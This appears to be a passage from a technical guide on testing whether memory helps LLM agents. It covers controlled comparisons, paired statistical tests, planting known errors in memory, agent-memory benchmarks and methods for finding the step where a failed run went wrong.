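Links to sources make it easier to keep stored facts current and consistent. Zep's *Context Graph overview* explains that the service connects each fact to the messages it came from, so a developer can see whether the user reported a move or the model misread a remark about a trip. It also warns that knowing a fact's source doesn't guarantee that the source or the fact is correct. If the user gave the wrong moving date, the linked message will contain the same mistake.

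## Testing whether memory helps

An agent that does well with memory might have done just as well without it. To find out, a developer can run the same agent on the same tasks several times, changing only the contents of its memory between runs.

### The same tasks with four kinds of memory

A basic test has five steps:

1. Split the tasks into one set for building the memory and another for testing it. Keep near-duplicates in the same set, so that the agent can't succeed by copying an old answer.
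2. Let the agent work through the first set in its usual way, then save a copy of its memory.
3. Run every test task under four conditions: no memory, the agent's own memory, an error-free memory, and irrelevant text of the same length as the text its own memory supplies. Before each task, restore the saved memory and the starting state of the environment.
4. Repeat each condition several times, and compare the results task by task.
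5. Plant one known error in a copy of the memory and follow its effects.

A developer can make the error-free memory by correcting the agent's own records, as Xiong and colleagues did with the driving agent's paths.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Own memory and no memory | The overall effect of the memory |
| Irrelevant text and no memory | The effect of a longer context |
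| Own memory and irrelevant text | The effect of what the memory contains |
| Error-free memory and own memory | The harm done by errors in the memory |

If the agent still fails with the error-free memory, a false record isn't the cause. The software may not have retrieved the right record, or the model may have ignored it or been unable to do the task.

In *MemDelta*, Wang (2026) ran a similar comparison on the 500 questions of LongMemEval. GPT-4o-mini answered 2.2% correctly with no memory, 3.2% with random passages of past conversation, and 47.2% when the software searched the conversations for relevant passages. Extra text alone made almost no difference, so the gain came from the content of the relevant passages.

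The tasks must also require the memory. *DolphinBench* (2026) checks this by requiring that an agent complete each test with the relevant history and fail without it. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) pairs each memory with tasks it should help with and, as controls, tasks of the same kind that it shouldn't help with and random tasks. If a memory raised scores equally on all three, it would be helping for some reason other than the information in it.

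### Keeping the comparison fair

Freezing the memory in step 3 means every test task measures the same memory. If the agent kept writing to memory during testing, a mistake on the second task could cause a failure on the tenth.

The order of the tasks that build the memory matters too. In *Evo-Memory*, Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) used two benchmarks to test an agent that retrieved similar past runs. It averaged 57% when easy tasks came first and 69% when hard tasks did. A developer should therefore build separate memories from several random task orders and test them all. Repeating the test with one saved memory measures only the variation in the agent's behavior, and that memory may have been unusually good or bad.

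A test of memory should keep everything except the memory system fixed. On 88 questions, Wang found that Mem0 scored 72.7% and a plain search of the conversations scored 61.4%, but the plain search scored 73.9% with a better embedding model. The choice of language model can also reverse a result. Giving the model the full history instead of search results raised accuracy by 14 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and lowered it by 31 for Claude Sonnet, which often replied that the information wasn't there.

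The comparison should include the model calls and time needed to write the memory as well as to use it. In Wang's test, Mem0 made more than 1,000 model calls and took about two hours to process the history behind each question. The plain search needed no model calls to build its index.

Accuracy and consistency need separate figures. Suppose an agent attempts each of 100 tasks four times:

| | Right every time | Mixed results | Wrong every time | Accuracy |
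|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 50 | 30 | 20 | 65% |
| With memory | 60 | 5 | 35 | 62.5% |

In this invented example, half the attempts at tasks with mixed results succeed. The memory raises the number of tasks with consistent results from 70 to 95, but accuracy falls because many of the tasks whose results used to vary now fail every time.

### Telling a gain from chance

Suppose a developer runs 200 tasks once with memory and once without:

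| | Right with memory | Wrong with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Right without memory | 110 | 18 |
| Wrong without memory | 30 | 42 |

Memory fixes 30 tasks and breaks 18, so accuracy rises from 64% to 70%. The 152 tasks with the same result both times give no information about which condition is better. If memory made no difference, each of the other 48 would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 is

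p = 2 × P(X ≥ 30) ≈ 0.11

where X is the number of heads in 48 tosses. The factor of 2 covers equally uneven splits in the other direction. This is the exact form of McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results. A gain this large would appear about one time in nine by chance, so the test does not establish that memory helped. It doesn't establish that memory was useless either, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about one point to a gain of about 13.

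If memory had fixed 12 tasks and broken none, accuracy would also have risen by six points, but the evidence would be much stronger, with p at about 0.0005. A report should therefore give the numbers of tasks fixed and broken as well as the difference. The 18 broken tasks are also worth reading one by one, since the same false record in memory may have caused several of the failures.

Some tasks change from right to wrong between any two runs. Running the no-memory condition twice shows how many change even without memory. The test also treats the tasks as independent. This is reasonable if the memory is frozen, but the result then applies only to that memory. To judge the method that built it, the developer has to compare memories built from several task orders.

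### Planting one known error

Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in the history of a single run. A developer can also plant them in long-term memory, but should let the agent keep writing to memory during the test, because the error may spread into new records.

Suppose one copy of the calendar agent's memory contains a correct note that London is five hours ahead of New York, and another copy contains a false note that the times are the same. The agent handles the same series of bookings 20 times from each copy. The results might look like this:

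| London booking | Wrong with false note | Wrong with correct note | False note still in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Fifth | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Tenth | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

By the tenth booking, the false note is gone from 14 runs, but the agent still gets 11 bookings wrong. At least five of those mistakes happened in runs without the note, and judging by the correct copy, only about one would have happened anyway. The agent is probably copying bookings it stored while the note was there.

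The developer needs a rule for what counts as repeating the error. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) counts a text only if it states the whole error, must assume it, or relies on it directly. Quoting the error to reject it doesn't count. The paper separately measures whether the error is in the memory and whether it appears in the agent's answers. The agent gets the same direct question with and without the error in its memory, because ordinary conversation may not bring the error up.

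An agent may repeat a mistake, such as trying again to open a container it already knows is unusable, and still finish the task. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) records the repeated mistake even when the agent recovers.

Tests should also check whether corrections last. In the ledger experiment, eight runs recovered after a single reminder, but four of them later went wrong again. Serval also reports a run that returned to the right count only briefly. A test that stopped at the first right answer would have counted all five of these runs as successes.

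#### What planted errors do in practice

Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, gave web-browsing agents plausible but wrong advice and compared each run with one without advice. On the first step, the five models followed the advice in 63 to 72% of tasks. The table shows success rates on the tasks where they followed it.

| Model | No advice | Wrong advice at every step |
|---|---|---|
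| Gemma 4 E4B | 23.4% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 38.1% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.4% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.3% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 49.0% | 23.5% |

The models that did best without advice had the largest drops in success, partly because their success rates had further to fall. Only the drops for the last two were statistically significant. Advice about an unrelated task on the same website changed success by no more than three points, so extra text doesn't explain the harm. However, Chen and colleagues chose tasks whose outcome had already changed when one of the Qwen models was given advice, so the drops would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks.

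Planted errors can also last a long time. *MemDoctor* (2026) reports that changing a stored value raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points over matched controls, and that 80% of the changed values were still in memory at the end of the conversation. *StateWise* (2026) compares correct, corrupted and deleted versions of one record, and finds that deleting the corrupted record reduces the harm but leaves the agent without information it needs.

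### Benchmarks built from sequences of tasks

Several public benchmarks give an agent a series of tasks and let its memory grow. In *StreamBench* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2024), the agent answers questions from one dataset in random order and is told after each answer whether it was right. Its score is its accuracy over the whole series. The table shows averages for GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. In the last row, the three models took turns and shared one memory.

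| What the agent could retrieve | Medical diagnosis | Using software tools | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.9% | 61.4% | 37.7% |
| All past answers, marked right or wrong | 54.0% | 64.3% | 35.5% |
| Only right answers | 70.6% | 71.3% | 41.3% |
| Only right answers, from all three models | 83.5% | 75.9% | 43.1% |

These models did not benefit from wrong answers, even when they were labeled as wrong, though newer agents have benefited from labeled failures. Storing only right answers also helped GPT-4o, whose score on diagnosis rose from 70.6% to 92.0%. Wu and colleagues repeated the test with five random orders, and the ranking of the methods stayed mostly the same.

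Evo-Memory extends this design to ten datasets, including household tasks and simulated science experiments. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a basic agent averaged 24% success across four interactive environments, and an agent that retrieved similar past runs averaged 63%. An agent using ReMem, a method by Wei and colleagues that also lets the model edit its memory as it works, averaged 78%. On questions that needed only one answer, the same three agents averaged 54%, 59% and 58%. ReMem's gains tended to be larger on datasets with similar tasks, so an average over many datasets may not predict the benefit for a particular agent.

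In both benchmarks, an agent could in principle solve every task without having seen the earlier ones. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead contains 701 tasks whose parts depend on each other. Each part is a separate session, so the agent needs its memory to know what happened in earlier ones. In one shopping task, the agent buys a television, a compact soundbar and then a wall mount. The instructions rule out pairing a low-profile mount with a compact soundbar, but one agent bought the low-profile mount after its search failed to return the soundbar's description.

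These are the shares of whole tasks completed with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in the study:

| Memory | Shopping | Group travel | Web search | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 13% | 0% | 6% | 37% |
| Search by embedding | 4% | 0% | 27% | 37% |
| MemoRAG | 1% | 0% | 35% | 30% |
| Letta (based on MemGPT) | 0% | 0% | 23% | 16% |
| Mem0 with graph | 0% | 0% | 21% | 17% |

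No memory was best at everything. Searching past sessions helped most with web research, where the history of a task often exceeded 120,000 tokens.

The zeros for travel partly reflect strict scoring. Each traveler's plan has 30 slots, and the agent has to plan for five to eight travelers without a mistake. With its full history, Sonnet satisfied 89% of the individual requirements. If it met each of 30 requirements independently at that rate, only about 3% of single plans would be perfect. But scoring individual requirements can overstate performance, because new travelers follow the first traveler's plan unless they ask for a change, so copying that plan may earn credit. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) corrects for this by scoring only the slots the user asks about in the current session.

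A benchmark can also be too hard to show differences between memory systems. *Harness the Memory* (2026) reports partial scores of only 2.6 to 4.0% on the travel tasks for every memory system tested with the small model Qwen3-8B.

### Recalling information and acting on it

He and colleagues contrast these results with the nearly perfect scores that memory systems reach on recall benchmarks, which ask questions about past conversations. The contrast alone doesn't show that recall is a poor guide to performance, since the MemoryArena tasks are also harder in other ways. The researchers therefore gave agents the correct results of earlier sessions, along with short descriptions of how to proceed. Success rose from 26% to 42% in mathematics, but only from 6% to 11% in web search and by less than two percentage points in shopping. Most failures must have had causes other than missing information.

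*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) reports a similar gap within one benchmark. When agents received exactly the memories they needed, they answered nearly all the recall questions correctly but still made mistakes when using tools and producing documents. Telling them which tools to use, in what order, and where to find each input helped much more with those tasks than with recall.

Recall scores can also fail to distinguish between memory designs. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) describes a minimal memory that matched published systems on three recall benchmarks when all used the same model to answer. The designs differed clearly once agents had to act. Storing separate facts worked best for applying stated rules, while summaries worked best for following patterns the agent had seen. The minimal memory often retrieved a rule that the agent then failed to apply, and presenting the rules more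 clearly closed most of the gap. A recall test can therefore rule out a memory that loses information, but developers still have to test the agent on the kind of work it will do.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

When a run fails, the last visible mistake may be only a consequence of an earlier one. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines the critical error as the earliest step where acting correctly, and continuing to do so, would have turned the failure into a success.

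They had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs. Besides the 50 critical errors, which decided the outcomes, there were 331 others. The agents later repaired 61.9% of these, 31.4% lasted until the end, and 6.6% were never repaired but did no harm, such as a miscount that no later decision used. Even if the agents repaired none of the critical errors, they repaired 54% of all the errors in these runs. A developer who stops at the first mistake in a log will therefore often pick one that the agent later fixed.

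TrajDebug, Qi and colleagues' method, has a model look for steps that contradict the instructions, earlier results or the agent's own reasoning, and quote both sides of each contradiction. It groups errors about the same fact, sets aside those that the agent repaired with little effort or that had no lasting effect, and chooses the critical error from the rest. It found the exact step in 34.1% of runs on average over seven datasets, compared with 25.7% when the same model read the run and answered directly.

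Long runs are harder to diagnose. The other methods found the critical step in 35 to 50% of the shortest runs but in fewer than 15% of the longest. TrajDebug found it in just over 20% of the longest runs. People also agreed less about long programming runs than about shorter customer-service runs.

The diagnoses can still be useful as lessons. Qi and colleagues stored diagnoses from a third of the tasks in three test sets and gave them to an agent working on the rest. The agent's success rate rose by 4.5 to 6.6 percentage points. These increases are consistent with solving only two, five and three more tasks in the three sets, so the benefit is uncertain.

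*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge every step of an agent's run. People labeled 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs as helpful, neutral or wrong. Once an agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it also counts as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake or moves to an unrelated part of the task. The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking turned on, labeled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first wrong step, or correctly found none, in only 65.8% of runs.

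Under this rule, one mistake followed by six dependent steps counts as seven wrong steps, so the share of wrong steps does not show how many separate mistakes an agent made. The rule can also make a weak agent look good. The smallest agent in the study completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it often gave up before a mistake could affect many later steps.

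Automatic diagnosis is often wrong, so a developer should treat its answer as a suggestion and test it. They can restore the run to just before the suspected step, correct that step, and let the agent continue several times. They can then repeat this without the correction to see how often the agent succeeds anyway. If the mistake came from memory, the developer can instead correct the stored record and rerun the whole task. *Magnolia* (2026), which describes an agent for computational chemistry, reports that correcting the agent's memory fixed its later behavior without changing the model or the agent's software.
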